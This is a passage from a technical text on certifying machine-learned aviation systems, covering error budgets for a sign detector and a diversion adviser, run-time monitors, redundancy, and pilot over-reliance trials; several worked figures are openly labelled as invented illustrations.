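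The derivation starts with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure condition back to the events that could cause it. Here the failure condition is a malfunction of the alert, and the events include faults in the warning display, the brake controller, other hardware and the sign detector. The detector's share, which Pai takes from the earlier study by Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024), is 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An average flight passes two signs, so the detector may miss a sign in at most one in 5,000 encounters (2 × 10⁻⁴).

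The system collects 12 images before it decides whether a sign is present. Conventional software counts the detections among the 12, in any order, and confirms a sign if there are enough. The camera has to detect a sign from 85 metres away. At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers 15.4 metres a second, so it travels 46 metres during the pilot's reaction time of 3 seconds and another 20 while braking. The remaining 19 metres give the system about 1.2 seconds, which is enough time to collect the 12 images.

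Pai then replaces the network with something much simpler. Each image of a sign is treated like the toss of a weighted coin, with the same probability p of a miss every time and no influence from one toss to the next. If six detections are enough for confirmation, the system overlooks the sign when seven or more of the 12 images are misses. The probability of that is

P(sign overlooked) = sum over k from 7 to 12 of C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ

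where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. With p = 0.1 the result is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of what the target allows. With p = 0.124 it reaches the target. A network that misses one image in ten can therefore belong to a system that overlooks one sign in 20,000, provided the coin is a fair description of the network.

The result is a chain of requirements:

| Applies to | Requirement | Source of the number |
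|---|---|---|
| Whole detector | Overlook a sign in fewer than 2 × 10⁻⁴ of encounters | Fault tree |
| Counting software | Confirm a sign if at least 6 of 12 images show a detection | Binomial formula |
| Network, over all the images it may meet | Miss at most 12.4% of sign images | Value of p at which the formula reaches the target |
| Network, in tests | Miss at most 10% of sign images | Value chosen below that limit |

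The third requirement concerns the generalization error, the network's error rate over everything it will encounter, which nobody can measure. Testers can only estimate it from a sample. Pai allows the estimate to be off by half the gap between the last two rows, which is 0.012, and accepts a chance of 1 in 1,000 that it is off by more. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sample average strays from the true one, then gives the number of samples:

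N ≥ ln(2 ÷ 0.001) ÷ (2 × 0.012²), which comes to 26,393

The answer depends on the probability model. Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues used the Poisson distribution instead, and accepted a miss rate of 0.19 per image with five detections for confirmation. In the binomial formula, those values give 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the limit Pai uses.

One of Pai's further requirements looks doubtful because, applied to each set of 12 images, it would reject a network that meets the safety target. It limits the share of misses in a set to 0.187, the expected share plus one standard deviation, which allows two misses but not three. A network that misses exactly 10% of images at random would produce three or more misses in about 11% of sets, and the system would still confirm nearly all of those signs.

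Pai also assumes that the camera works, that nothing corrupts the images in the system, and that nothing in view could be mistaken for a sign. The calculation covers only encounters in which a sign is present, so it leaves out false alarms. This matters for the choice of six detections because a lower threshold would allow a worse network but also make it easier for a few false detections to trigger the alert. Pai concedes that the requirements are too optimistic until the method covers false detections.

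### What an average conceals

The weakest assumption, as Pai acknowledges, is that each image is an independent coin toss. Twelve images taken within about a second show the same sign in the same light, so if the network misses the first, it will probably miss the second.

Suppose one sign in 100 is badly faded. The network misses 60% of the images of faded signs and 9.5% of the others. Its average miss rate is

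0.01 × 60% + 0.99 × 9.5% ≈ 10%

so it passes the test in the last row of the table. But the system fails to confirm a faded sign in about two encounters out of three, and so overlooks roughly 1 sign in 150. That is more than 30 times the permitted rate, with the same average as before.

Pai argues that the coin serves only to set the requirements, and that the finished detector still has to meet all of them on real image sequences, including the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter. This argument is sound, because such a test would expose misses on faded signs. Pai also argues that random misses lie between perfect and consistently wrong behaviour, so the derived figures are minimum requirements. That doesn't follow for the rate per image. If a network misses either all the images of a sign or none, its miss rate per image also has to be 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 500 times stricter than 10%. Testing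 only the average miss rate over single images therefore doesn't show that the system meets its target.

As with the runway detector, an average can hide how serious the errors are. Suppose two versions of the diversion adviser each rank airports in 1,000 test cases. The first makes ten errors, each putting an airport one place too low among equally safe ones. The second makes five errors, but in two of them it recommends a short, wet runway for an aircraft with damaged brakes. The second version is more accurate, at 99.5% against 99.0%, but more dangerous. The hazard assessment determines which errors to count.

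### An error budget for the adviser

For the misleading output in the hazard table, a dangerous error means that the model ranks first an airport where landing would greatly reduce the safety margins, although a safer one is within reach. Such an error does harm only if the crew use the adviser, the monitor misses the error and the crew accept the recommendation:

hazard rate = use rate × error probability × monitor miss probability × crew acceptance probability

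Suppose crews use the adviser 0.002 times per flight hour, which is once in 500 hours. The monitor is conventional software that compares the first airport's margins with the reported fault and removes the ranking if they are too thin. It misses 10% of dangerous errors, and crews accept half of the bad recommendations that get past it. With a target of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, the permitted error probability p follows from

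0.002 × p × 0.1 × 0.5 = 10⁻⁷

so p is 10⁻³, or one dangerous error in 1,000 uses. Without any credit for the monitor or the crew, 0.002 × p = 10⁻⁷, and p is 5 × 10⁻⁵, one in 20,000.

To test this, the engineers run the model on many cases and look for dangerous errors. If the probability of a dangerous error is p, the chance of seeing none in N independent cases is (1 − p)ᴺ, or roughly e^(−pN). That chance falls to 5% when pN is about 3. So if about 3/p cases produce no dangerous error, the engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the probability of one is at most p.

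| Credit taken for | Permitted error probability | Cases without a dangerous error |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor and crew | 10⁻³ | 3,000 |
| Monitor only | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 6,000 |
| Crew only | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |
| Neither | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |

The 240 reference cases that the captains judged are far too few. Even zero errors on them would support only a claim that the error probability is below 1.25%.

The model also has to be much better than its requirement to have a good chance of passing. A model that just meets a requirement of one dangerous error per 1,000 uses has only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without an error, while one that is ten times better has a 74% chance. If a single error appears, the engineers need about 4.7/p cases in all to make the same claim, or 4,700 instead of 3,000. If they retrain the model to remove that error, they can't run the same cases again, because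 the cases would no longer be new to it.

Collecting enough cases from real diversions is hardly practical. At one use per 500 flight hours, 3,000 uses take 1.5 million hours. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take five years to reach that number and a century to reach 60,000 uses. Most of the cases therefore have to be constructed and must resemble the diversions that crews will face. They also need to differ meaningfully from one another. Making 30 versions of each of 100 flights by changing the fuel by a few kilograms produces something closer to 100 cases than to 3,000.

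The same rule gives a direct test of the emergency-braking system. The system's limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ requires 15,000 encounters in which it confirms every sign, or about 34,500 at the stricter 99.9% confidence that Pai uses for the sample of images. The 26,393 images must also be independent, so they must come from about as many encounters. Testing by encounter therefore requires roughly the same number of encounters, and its result does not depend on how closely the 12 images of one sign resemble each other.

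These numbers all depend on the severity class. If the analysts had classified the misleading output as major, the target would be 10⁻⁵, and with credit for the monitor and crew, the model would be allowed a dangerous error in one use out of ten. Thirty cases would be enough to show that it met that limit. Boeing's classification of the MCAS hazard as major, which relied on assumptions about pilots, shows how much can depend on this step.

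The calculation is also optimistic because it assigns the whole allowance to the model. A real fault tree would assign the model only part of it, since a wrong runway length in the database or a display fault could produce the same misleading output. With a tenth of the allowance, the model would need 30,000 cases even with full credit for the monitor and crew.

The FAA would probably not accept the factor of 0.5 for the crew, because it does not consider it feasible to put numbers on crew errors. If a failure is recognisable and the response doesn't overload the pilots, the applicant may assume that they respond correctly. Otherwise the applicant has to change the task or the system. The crew would have no way to recognise a misleading ranking that looks valid, so the applicant could hardly claim any credit for them. The second row of the table, with 6,000 cases, is therefore more realistic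 than the first. The applicant also needs separate evidence for the monitor's 10%.

A reviewer could question the use rate too. The FAA accepts probabilities for operating conditions only if statistics or service experience support them, and it usually assigns a probability of 1 to conditions the aircraft is designed for. It also expects a failure specific to a particular flight operation to meet the target in that operation. If the authority treated diversions this way, the factor of 0.002 would no longer apply, the permitted error probability would fall to 2 × 10⁻⁶ even with both credits, and the test would need 1.5 million cases. The applicant should settle this with the authority before collecting data.

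### When the factors depend on each other

Multiplying the four numbers gives the right answer only if each was measured in cases where the earlier events had already occurred. The monitor's miss probability has to be measured on errors this model makes, and the acceptance probability on crews' responses to wrong recommendations that the monitor missed.

Suppose the engineers measured the monitor's 10% by inserting random errors into the ranking. In service, one dangerous error in five comes from an out-of-date runway report that the monitor reads as well. The monitor misses all of these and 10% of the rest:

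0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 10% = 28%

The crews' 50% came from a trial with all sorts of bad recommendations, many of them absurd. The monitor removes the absurd ones. Those that remain look sensible, and crews accept 90% of them. With a model that exactly meets its requirement, the hazard rate is

0.002 × 10⁻³ × 0.28 × 0.9 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁷

This is five times the target. At this severity, the FAA interprets "on the order of" to allow a factor of about three, so the adviser fails to meet the target even though the model has met its own requirement.

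The use rate can be linked to the error probability as well. Crews ask for help when something has gone wrong, and the model may be weakest in those conditions. Suppose one request in ten comes from an aircraft with one engine running, and the model is ten times more likely to make a dangerous error there. A test made up entirely of two-engine cases might give 10⁻³. The average over real requests would be

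0.9 × 10⁻³ + 0.1 × 10⁻² = 1.9 × 10⁻³

or nearly twice as high.

The FAA's definition of a single failure includes any set of failures that the applicant can't show to be independent. If the same runway report can make both the model and its monitor fail, the two failures count as one for that cause, and the applicant can't multiply their probabilities. If the outcome could be catastrophic, the design is unacceptable, however unlikely the failure is. Analysts look for shared causes with a common mode analysis, which covers shared hardware, shared data and shared mistakes in the specification.

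### Whether a model's errors should have probabilities

The error budget treats a trained model rather like a valve that sticks once in 1,000 uses. Many aviation engineers would object, because conventional practice separates hardware failures from development errors. A valve wears out at a measurable rate, whereas a mistake in a program is there from the first day and makes the program go wrong every time the circumstances trigger it. DO-178C therefore relies on the assurance level for software rather than failure probabilities, and fault trees normally leave software errors out. The FAA likewise defines errors as possible causes of failures but not as failures themselves, and intends its probability figures only for causes that are "statistically controllable".

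Pai includes the sign detector in the fault tree and acknowledges that this departs from convention. Pai's argument doesn't require the network to behave randomly. A frozen network is wrong on a fixed set of inputs, and its probability of failure is the total frequency with which the aircraft meets those inputs. Delseny and colleagues call learning algorithms "fundamentally stochastic" and list probabilistic assessment as their first main challenge. Pai's account is more exact for a frozen model, because the randomness comes from the images the camera captures.

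Aviation has refused to assign failure probabilities to conventional software, although the same argument could be made for doing so. The sign detector differs because its developers accept some of the errors they find. If a tester finds that the cabin-pressure software ignores a valid reading, a programmer corrects it. But the developers may ship a sign detector that misses 8% of images, because its requirement allows 10%. Somebody has to measure that error rate, because careful record-keeping can't reveal whether it is 8% or 30%.

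The stronger objection is that nobody knows exactly how often an aircraft will meet each kind of input over 20 years. An airport may repaint its signs, or an airline may open routes to the far north. Pai accepts that the probability stays constant only as long as the mix of inputs does. Ordinary hardware has a milder version of this problem. A valve fails more often in salt air, for example, but engineers have decades of service records for valves.

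An applicant might also use the budget to excuse a fault that needs fixing. For example, testers may find that the adviser always favours the short runway at one airport. The error may be rare enough overall to fit within 10⁻³, but it will recur for every crew who divert there in the same conditions, because every aircraft in the fleet carries the same model. The FAA holds that a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not sufficient for a catastrophic failure if relevant experience indicates that the failure can happen, which suggests how to treat such a case.

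Most people working on the question want both kinds of evidence. Pai expects regulators to require probability targets for learned components in addition to assurance levels. Durand and colleagues would treat the model as a closed box, much as engineers do when they qualify hardware, and require both a calculated failure probability and a development process suited to the assurance level. They note that EASA regards the probability as necessary but not sufficient. Nobody has settled how much of each is enough. Agogino and colleagues leave open both how to determine a learned component's criticality and how much evidence is needed for a given criticality.

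For the adviser, the combination is workable. The assurance level governs how carefully the team writes requirements, controls its data and keeps records. The error budget supplies the pass mark for the test, which the level can't provide. A third rule should go with them: *the team shall analyse every dangerous error it finds individually, even if the total stays within the budget.*

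## Dividing requirements among the model, its monitors and the pilot

The hazard assessment put the diversion adviser at level B, but the draft ED-324 covers trained models only up to level C. The engineers can close this gap by adding conventional parts that stop the model's dangerous errors from reaching the crew. Those parts and the two pilots then need their own requirements.

### Five ways to protect a function from its model

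In the simplest design, the model's output goes straight to the display. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson et al., 2023) points out that the model must then meet every safety requirement of the function. Because engineers have no widely accepted way to determine a learned component's failure rate, this design is probably acceptable only where little depends on the output.

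The other designs add conventional parts. The first four rows of the table apply to the adviser, and the last applies to an unmanned aircraft steered by a trained model. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Design | Must detect | Deadline | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Weather reports over 60 minutes old, a position over 30 seconds old, or a flight outside the operating conditions | Before the model runs | The model does not run, and the display names the failed condition |
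| Output check | A first-ranked airport whose runway margin is too thin for the reported fault | Within 1 second, before the ranking appears | The display withholds the ranking |
| Dissimilar redundancy | Two differently built rankers that put different airports first | Within 1 second, before the ranking appears | The display shows both airports as equal |
| Simpler fallback | No output from the model | 4 seconds after the request | Conventional software lists the usable airports by flying time |
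| Run-time assurance | An aircraft about to leave its permitted airspace | At least 343 metres before the boundary | A conventional autopilot takes over and turns the aircraft back |

An input filter works for limits that engineers know in advance. For example, if tests showed that a camera-based model performs badly in low light, a separate light sensor could switch the model off at dusk. But engineers find such weaknesses while developing the model, perhaps to level C, and the filter's requirements need evidence at the filter's own, higher level. Filters for inputs that are merely unusual are often trained models themselves, and some inputs that mislead a model look ordinary.

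An output check doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer, but someone has to define what counts as a safe answer. The check also has to use the same data as the model. If the model ranked the airports using one fuel reading and the monitor uses one taken ten seconds later, the monitor may reject a ranking that was correct.

A fallback helps only if something detects that the model has failed. Loss of output is easy to detect, but in the simplest version of this design the model would have to detect its own wrong answers, and Fenn and colleagues know of little evidence that such self-diagnosis works. A simple fallback therefore covers only the adviser's mildest failure, which is loss of output.

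Run-time assurance combines these ideas. Monitors watch the model's inputs, outputs or effects, and a switch hands control to a trusted function before the situation becomes unsafe. The deadline follows from what that function needs in order to recover. Suppose the unmanned aircraft flies at 40 metres a second. The monitor and switch need half a second, and the autopilot takes another second to bank the aircraft to 30 degrees, so the aircraft covers 60 metres before it starts to turn. The radius of the turn is

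40² ÷ (9.81 × tan 30°) ≈ 283 metres

which makes 343 metres in still air, and more with a tailwind. The engineers also need a rule for giving control back to the model, or the aircraft may keep flying up to the line and being turned away.

Fenn and colleagues find compelling evidence that run-time assurance works in aviation, and cite an automatic system that prevents collisions with the ground. A monitor can predict such a collision from the aircraft's position and a terrain map, without a neural network.

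Conventional software can also alter the model's output instead of blocking it. For example, it could enlarge the box that a runway detector draws around a vehicle, so that the box always contains the whole vehicle. This compensates for a badly placed box but doesn't help when the detector misses a vehicle. Another proposal, from research on cars, replaces an uncertain estimate with a worst-case value and tolerates more uncertainty when the risk seems low. Fenn and colleagues object that this conflicts with aviation's fail-safe principle, which reserves safety margins for conditions nobody foresaw.

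### The case for simple guards

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues for placing as little trust as possible in the model. Traditional assurance requires engineers to understand the critical parts of a system almost completely, which they can't do for a neural network.

Testing cannot replace that understanding at the highest levels either. If a system has run for n hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, its chance of running for another n hours without failing is about even. Demonstrating a catastrophic failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would therefore take around 115,000 years of testing. For conventional software, engineers who have good reasons to believe that it contains no faults can multiply the value of their test hours by about ten, then extend the claim year by year as the fleet grows. They may not have such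 reasons for a set of learned weights.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want a guard that engineers can understand completely, and whose safety argument needs few or no assumptions about the AI. The boundary monitor on the unmanned aircraft is such a guard. It keeps the aircraft inside its airspace whether the model steers well or at random, although it will intervene all the time if the model is bad.

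They also suggest changing the concept of operations to make a guard possible. For example, a driverless shuttle bus needs sophisticated perception in mixed traffic but not on its own track. The adviser's engineers did something similar when they limited it to ranking airports from a fixed database. Bloomfield and Rushby note that analysis tools can often check a plan or schedule regardless of how a model produced it. A list of airports can be checked in this way, since it is much easier to check whether a runway is long enough than to decide which airport is best.

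### Guards that need perception

The runway detector that operates the brakes is much harder to guard. A conventional guard can check the aircraft's speed and the remaining runway, but not whether there is a vehicle ahead. If it gets that information from the neural network, it will approve braking when the network falsely detects a vehicle. Bloomfield and Rushby call a system "assuredly guarded" only if its guards work without AI, in perception as well as in action.

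The engineers could give the guard a cruder sensor, such as a forward-looking radar with conventional software. In cars, such guards act late and abruptly, and they cover only some dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American tests in which automatic emergency braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions. They would put a second AI-based system between the primary system and the crude guard. Nuclear plants have a similar arrangement, in which a limitation system keeps the reactor within bounds so that the shutdown system rarely has to act. The middle system needs only modest evidence because safety depends on the crude guard.

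This ladder does not fully apply to take-off. A car can usually reach a safe state by stopping, but an aircraft close to take-off speed with too little runway left cannot. Above a certain speed, it may be best for the guard to keep the brakes off and leave the decision to the pilots.

ADS-B, the position broadcasts from other aircraft, provides a partial guard for the traffic detector. If a broadcast places an aircraft in the camera's view and the network hasn't detected it, conventional software can raise an alert. But this doesn't work for a glider without a transmitter, which is the kind of traffic the camera is there to find. For the assistant that searches the manuals, a guard can compare a quoted paragraph character by character with the aircraft's own manual, but it can't check whether the paragraph answers the question.

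### How the design affects the evidence

Fenn and colleagues describe current practice, in which engineers can build a level A function by combining a simple level A monitor with a complex level C function. The adviser's engineers would similarly put the monitor at level B and the model at level C.

This relief applies to a level A function with run-time assurance only if the monitor detects every failure condition of the model in all operating conditions and no failure of the model can disable the monitor. Fenn and colleagues think that isolating the monitor is achievable in principle, but they are unsure whether complete detection is feasible for a learned function. Engineers also can't use the monitor to lower the model's level if they have already lowered it because of some other protection in the aircraft.

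The adviser falls short of complete detection because its error budget assumed that the monitor misses 10% of dangerous errors. The engineers can get closer by defining a dangerous error as something the monitor can calculate. For example, a ranking could count as dangerous if the runway at the first airport is less than 1.4 times the landing distance for the reported fault, while another airport on the list has at least that margin. With correct data, the monitor catches every error that fits this definition. The 10% then has to cover wrong data and dangerous rankings that the definition leaves out, and the authority may still reject the argument.

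The engineers can also undo the benefit by letting the model and the monitor share software. Suppose both use the same routine to convert runway lengths from feet to metres. A fault in that routine could give both the same overstated length for a short runway, so the routine needs the monitor's level of assurance.

Some designs don't reduce the requirements on the model. In the Safety Nets, for example, a small table corrects a collision avoidance network, but only one of the two produces the advice at any moment, and nothing checks it. Fenn and colleagues treat this as a single-channel design, so the network, the table and the switch between them must each meet the full requirements. The design saves memory but doesn't make the network easier to approve.

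### Copies that fail together

Aircraft designers often install several computers for one function so that the others can outvote a broken one. Three copies of one frozen model would also protect against a broken computer. But if all three receive the same image, they all make the same mistake, and voting cannot catch it. This is a common-mode failure, in which a single cause makes supposedly redundant parts fail together.

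Two models with different structures and training data are better than one, but it's hard to know how much better. If each failed on one image in 10,000, independently of the other, both would fail together on one in 100 million. But if one image in 100,000 shows something missing from both sets of training data, such as a mattress on the runway, and both models fail on it, the pair fails at least 1,000 times as often as it would if the failures were independent. New difficult cases also seem to keep appearing as developers work through them. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that diverse parts are generally more reliable than a single one, but hold that there is no feasible way to validate independence and no strong reason to expect it.

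Language models have the same problem. *AeroCopilotBench* reports that in simulated emergencies, models omitted steps across repeated runs and deviated from the handbook where general knowledge about flying differs from what the particular aircraft requires. Running one model three times may recover a step that it dropped once, but it will not correct a habit from training that appears in all three answers.

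Dissimilar parts also need a rule for resolving disagreements. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Its radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle, other and unknown, partly because it gave priority first to one sensor and then to another. As a result, it never correctly predicted her path.

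### False alarms and missed errors

The limit of 1.4 in the adviser's monitor is a choice. Suppose that at this limit the monitor misses 10% of the rankings that captains would call dangerous and withholds 2% of the good ones. At a limit of 1.6, it misses 2% and withholds 15%. In 100,000 uses of a model that makes one dangerous error per 2,000 uses:

| Limit | Dangerous rankings stopped | Dangerous rankings missed | Good rankings withheld |
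|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 45 | 5 | 1,999 |
| 1.6 | 49 | 1 | 14,993 |

Even with the lower limit, the monitor withholds 44 good rankings for every dangerous one it stops, because dangerous rankings are rare. A better model would make the ratio worse. If the monitor displayed a warning and left the ranking on screen, crews would learn that the warning is nearly always wrong, so the engineers have the monitor remove the ranking.

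The adviser can tolerate needless losses of its output because losing it is a minor failure. At 0.002 uses per flight hour, the higher limit causes about 3 × 10⁻⁴ needless losses per hour, within the target of 10⁻³. Pilots would probably stop opening a page that refuses to rank airports one time in seven, so usefulness, rather than the loss target, determines how high the limit can be. For the automatic brakes, a false alarm near take-off speed is itself a hazard. Making that system more sensitive would prevent some accidents but cause others, so its engineers need better information rather than a different limit.

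### Requirements for the pilot

In conventional avionics, the pilot is usually the last protection. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a report for NASA, explains that current assurance relies on an automated function handing authority to a human when something goes wrong. It warns that this handover becomes less dependable if the crew's understanding of the aircraft's state diverges from the data the automation is using. Boeing's untested assumptions about how pilots would respond to MCAS show why the handover needs requirements and evidence, like any other part of the system.

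Pilots using the adviser have 3 minutes to choose an airport. Suppose the ranking takes 5 seconds to appear, checking the first airport against the charts takes 60 seconds, a radio call about the runway takes 45, and agreeing on a decision takes 30, for a total of 140 seconds. If the crew reject the first airport, checking the next one takes another 105 seconds, which brings the total to 245 and exceeds the 180-second limit. The requirements therefore give the crew enough time to accept good advice, but not to reject bad advice and check another airport. The engineers have to extend the limit where the problem on board permits it, or find a faster check.

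A useful check of the runway length needs a source separate from the adviser, such as the charts, the flight management computer or a controller who can see the runway. Reading the length from the adviser's own display would be quickest, but it would only compare the adviser's data with itself. Radioing the controller is particularly valuable because an out-of-date runway report misleads both the model and the monitor, and the pilot could not detect the error from the screen.

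Workload determines when the pilots can check anything. After an engine fails, the crew must first secure it, and the aircraft may fly many miles in the meantime. The adviser should therefore calculate the ranking when the crew open the page, not when the engine fails. One pilot has to keep flying, so the other must be able to do every check alone.

The pilots also need the authority to ignore the advice. They must be able to dismiss the ranking with one action and without giving a reason, and the airline must not treat a different choice as a deviation they have to explain.

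### The JARVIS and Learjet trials

Two recent trials tested assistants with professional pilots. In the first, part of the European research project JARVIS, 21 commercial pilots tested the cockpit assistant AIR-DA in a simulator from 29 September to 30 October 2025 (DLR, 2025). Collins Aerospace and Boeing developed the assistant. During taxi and take-off, it follows the pilot's radio exchanges and helps with air traffic control clearances. In the cruise, it supports situation awareness and decisions, and later it helps prepare for landing.

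Each pilot went through three situations, once with AIR-DA and once without. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, recorded their decisions about the rest of the flight, measured workload and situation awareness, and asked about trust. They want to know how much such an assistant could support a pilot who is alone in the cockpit for part or all of a flight. *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, from the European Commission's research service CORDIS, also describes the evaluation as still under way.

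*Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (Beach, 2026) describes the other trial, which took place in flight. In it, 24 pilots from the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a Learjet 25 through two scenarios, once without an assistant and once with it. The assistant runs on an iPad and searches the aircraft's documents for guidance on a fault. The same Stanford laboratory had earlier built *LeRAAT*, an adviser that worked only in a simulator. The researchers measured workload, decision-making and how well the pilots diagnosed failures that were hard to interpret. In January 2026 they were still analysing the data and planned to publish a paper, as FlightGlobal also reported.

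Neither team appears to have published results, so the trials provide no evidence yet that either assistant helps. When the results come, they should show whether pilots using the assistants work faster, look at the right things and feel less burdened. A student at the school who was on the Learjet test team said the flights had helped him understand which information pilots trusted and what they asked next under pressure. Developers can turn such observations into display requirements.

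We may learn much less from the trials about whether pilots catch wrong advice. Researchers have to plant wrong advice to measure that, and they do not mention doing so in any of the published descriptions. Even a perfect score would prove little with groups this small. If all 21 JARVIS pilots had faced one planted error and caught it, the researchers could claim with 95% confidence only that pilots miss no more than about 13% of such errors. With 24 pilots, that limit would be about 12%.

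Planted errors are also much more common than real ones. If the adviser's model makes one dangerous error per 2,000 uses and is used once per 500 flight hours, it makes a dangerous error once in a million hours. A pilot who flies 20,000 hours in a career has about a 2% chance of ever being on board when one occurs. Trial results are therefore likely to be optimistic, because people in a trial expect something to go wrong and a crew who have seen 40 good rankings do not. Airlines would have to give pilots practice with wrong advice in the simulator, because they will hardly ever encounter it in service. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* recommends more research on human-AI interaction in particular.

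### Over-reliance in simulated diversions

One published experiment tested flawed advice on the adviser's own task. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) had 32 professional pilots from four German airlines choose diversion airports in an A320 simulator. Eight pilots used each of four versions of the software. The first showed a table of airports, and the second added up to three recommendations. The third coloured possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight but recommended nothing, and the fourth combined these hints with recommendations in an emergency. A hand-tuned formula, not a trained model, produced the recommendations.

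In the critical scenario, Hamburg closed an hour before landing and the software recommended Hanover. Hanover looked like a good choice, but the crews of every other flight to Hamburg would also want to go there, and the software did not consider traffic. The researchers had told the pilots that the software ignored anything the table didn't show.

| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Rejected Hanover because of traffic |
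|---|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Hints and recommendations | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The difference between one pilot and six is statistically significant (p = 0.02 in a one-sided test), but the size of the effect is very uncertain, with a 95% interval for the ratio of 0.92 to 39. The last column is less clear-cut, because two of the pilots with only the table avoided Hanover for a different reason: Berlin was closer. The same test on five against two gives a p-value of about 0.16. The experiment is therefore good evidence that recommendations can steer professionals towards a flawed choice, but weaker evidence that they stop pilots from thinking of traffic.

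The pilots' behaviour supports the stronger reading to some extent. In the recommendations group, the two pilots who thought of traffic had both set the recommendations aside and generated their own options. The software's colours also influenced pilots. It marked slightly wet runways, including Berlin's, in red, which led some pilots to look at Hanover even though they considered the wet runway harmless.

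Recommendations did not clearly save time either. After an engine failure, pilots with recommendations decided about 85 seconds sooner on average than those with only the table, a difference just short of statistical significance. In the medical emergency they were no faster, because they had to verify a recommendation they weren't prepared for.

Some of the same researchers conclude that software should help pilots gather information and leave the choice to them. Storath, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, found that pilots seemed to prefer unobtrusive support to a ranking at decision time. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) makes the same case and identifies collecting and combining information as the main difficulty in a diversion. But seventeen of the 32 pilots found recommendations helpful or asked for them, while eleven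 rejected them or found them unhelpful.

One pilot compared the problem to a captain who names an airport before asking the first officer, who then agrees. The adviser's engineers can apply the usual remedy by hiding the ranking until the crew have marked their own choice. Zhang and colleagues report that such measures reduce over-reliance in other fields but that users dislike them. They also take time, so the engineers hide the ranking only when the destination is unavailable, the situation that usually gives the crew the most time to decide.

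### The adviser's requirements, part by part

DLR has built a prototype with a similar purpose. It recalculates the landing distance to account for the fault and marks unsuitable runways in red, with the reason available on request. In Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz's *Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype*, 14 pilots tried it on two non-urgent failures and rated most features favourably. They also wanted to filter airports by medical care, maintenance, ground handling and whether a second runway was available if one closed. Seventeen of Zhang's pilots wanted to know exactly what the numbers on their own display included, such as whether the fuel figure counted the final reserve.

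The adviser's engineers use these findings in their allocation.

| Part | Level | Requirement | When advice is withheld, and what follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | B | Check the age of reports and position, and every operating condition, before the model runs | If any check fails, show no ranking and name the failed condition within 5 seconds |
| Airport filter | B | Remove airports that are closed, below the landing minima, too short, out of fuel range, or without another usable airport within 20 minutes | If no airport remains, list the nearest airports by distance, without a recommendation |
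| Ranking model | C | Rank the remaining airports, with at most one dangerous error in 2,000 uses | If there is no output after 4 seconds, list the usable airports by flying time |
| Output monitor | B | Compare the first airport's runway, crosswind and weather margins with fixed limits for the reported fault, within 1 second | If a margin is too thin and another airport's is not, remove the ranking and list the airports by flying time |
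| Display | B | Show flying time including the approach, fuel left after the reserve, runway margin for the fault, the weather and its age, the reasons for the rank, and "traffic not considered". Use red only for a limit that rules out a landing | If the destination is unavailable, hide the ranking until the crew have marked their own choice. Remove any ranking based on a position over 30 seconds old |
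| Pilots | – | Check the chosen airport against the charts, ask a controller about the runway and traffic, decide, and enter the route | If a check fails, reject the airport and check the next one |

The pilots have no assurance level, and the engineers claim no numerical credit for them, so the model's limit is one error in 2,000 uses. The label about traffic is the weakest entry in the table. Zhang's pilots had received the same information before they flew, and six of the eight who received recommendations chose Hanover anyway. The question to the controller is a stronger protection because it makes someone look at the traffic.

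At a small airfield at night, there may be no controller to ask. The crew then have no independent source for the state of the runway, and the requirement has to cover this case as well: *if nobody can confirm the runway's condition, the crew shall treat the airport as unchecked and prefer one where somebody can.*

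## Tracing requirements into data and a trained model

The diversion adviser's ranking model may make at most one dangerous error in 2,000 uses. Programmers cannot write this requirement directly as code, so the engineers have to express it in data, train a model on the data and install the model in the aircraft. They also have to keep records that let a reviewer trace the requirement to the installed model and back.

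### Where the conventional chain breaks

In the cabin-pressure software, a reviewer can use the records to trace the line of code that counts to five back to a low-level requirement for five consecutive readings, and from there to the designer who wanted to stop electrical noise from setting off the horn. DO-178C calls for such links in both directions, so that reviewers can find requirements that were never implemented and code that has no requirement behind it.

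Suppose the ranking model has 20,000 weights, and number 8,417 is −0.0362. (All figures for the adviser are invented.) This weight can affect any score the model calculates, whether a passenger is ill or a generator has failed, so it can't be traced to a particular requirement about runways or hospitals. The code that applies the weights is traceable, but that hardly helps, because it only does simple arithmetic.

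Vidot and colleagues conclude that engineers can no longer use traceability to show that they have implemented every requirement. Engineers also can't use it to find behavior that isn't in the requirements. If the model has learned to prefer airports with a maintenance base, for example, they won't find an extra line of code for that preference.

The engineers could write 20,000 requirements of the form "weight 8,417 shall be −0.0362". Every number would then trace to a requirement, but nobody would know any more about the adviser. An early proposal for approving such models came close to this.

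### The level D workflow and what followed

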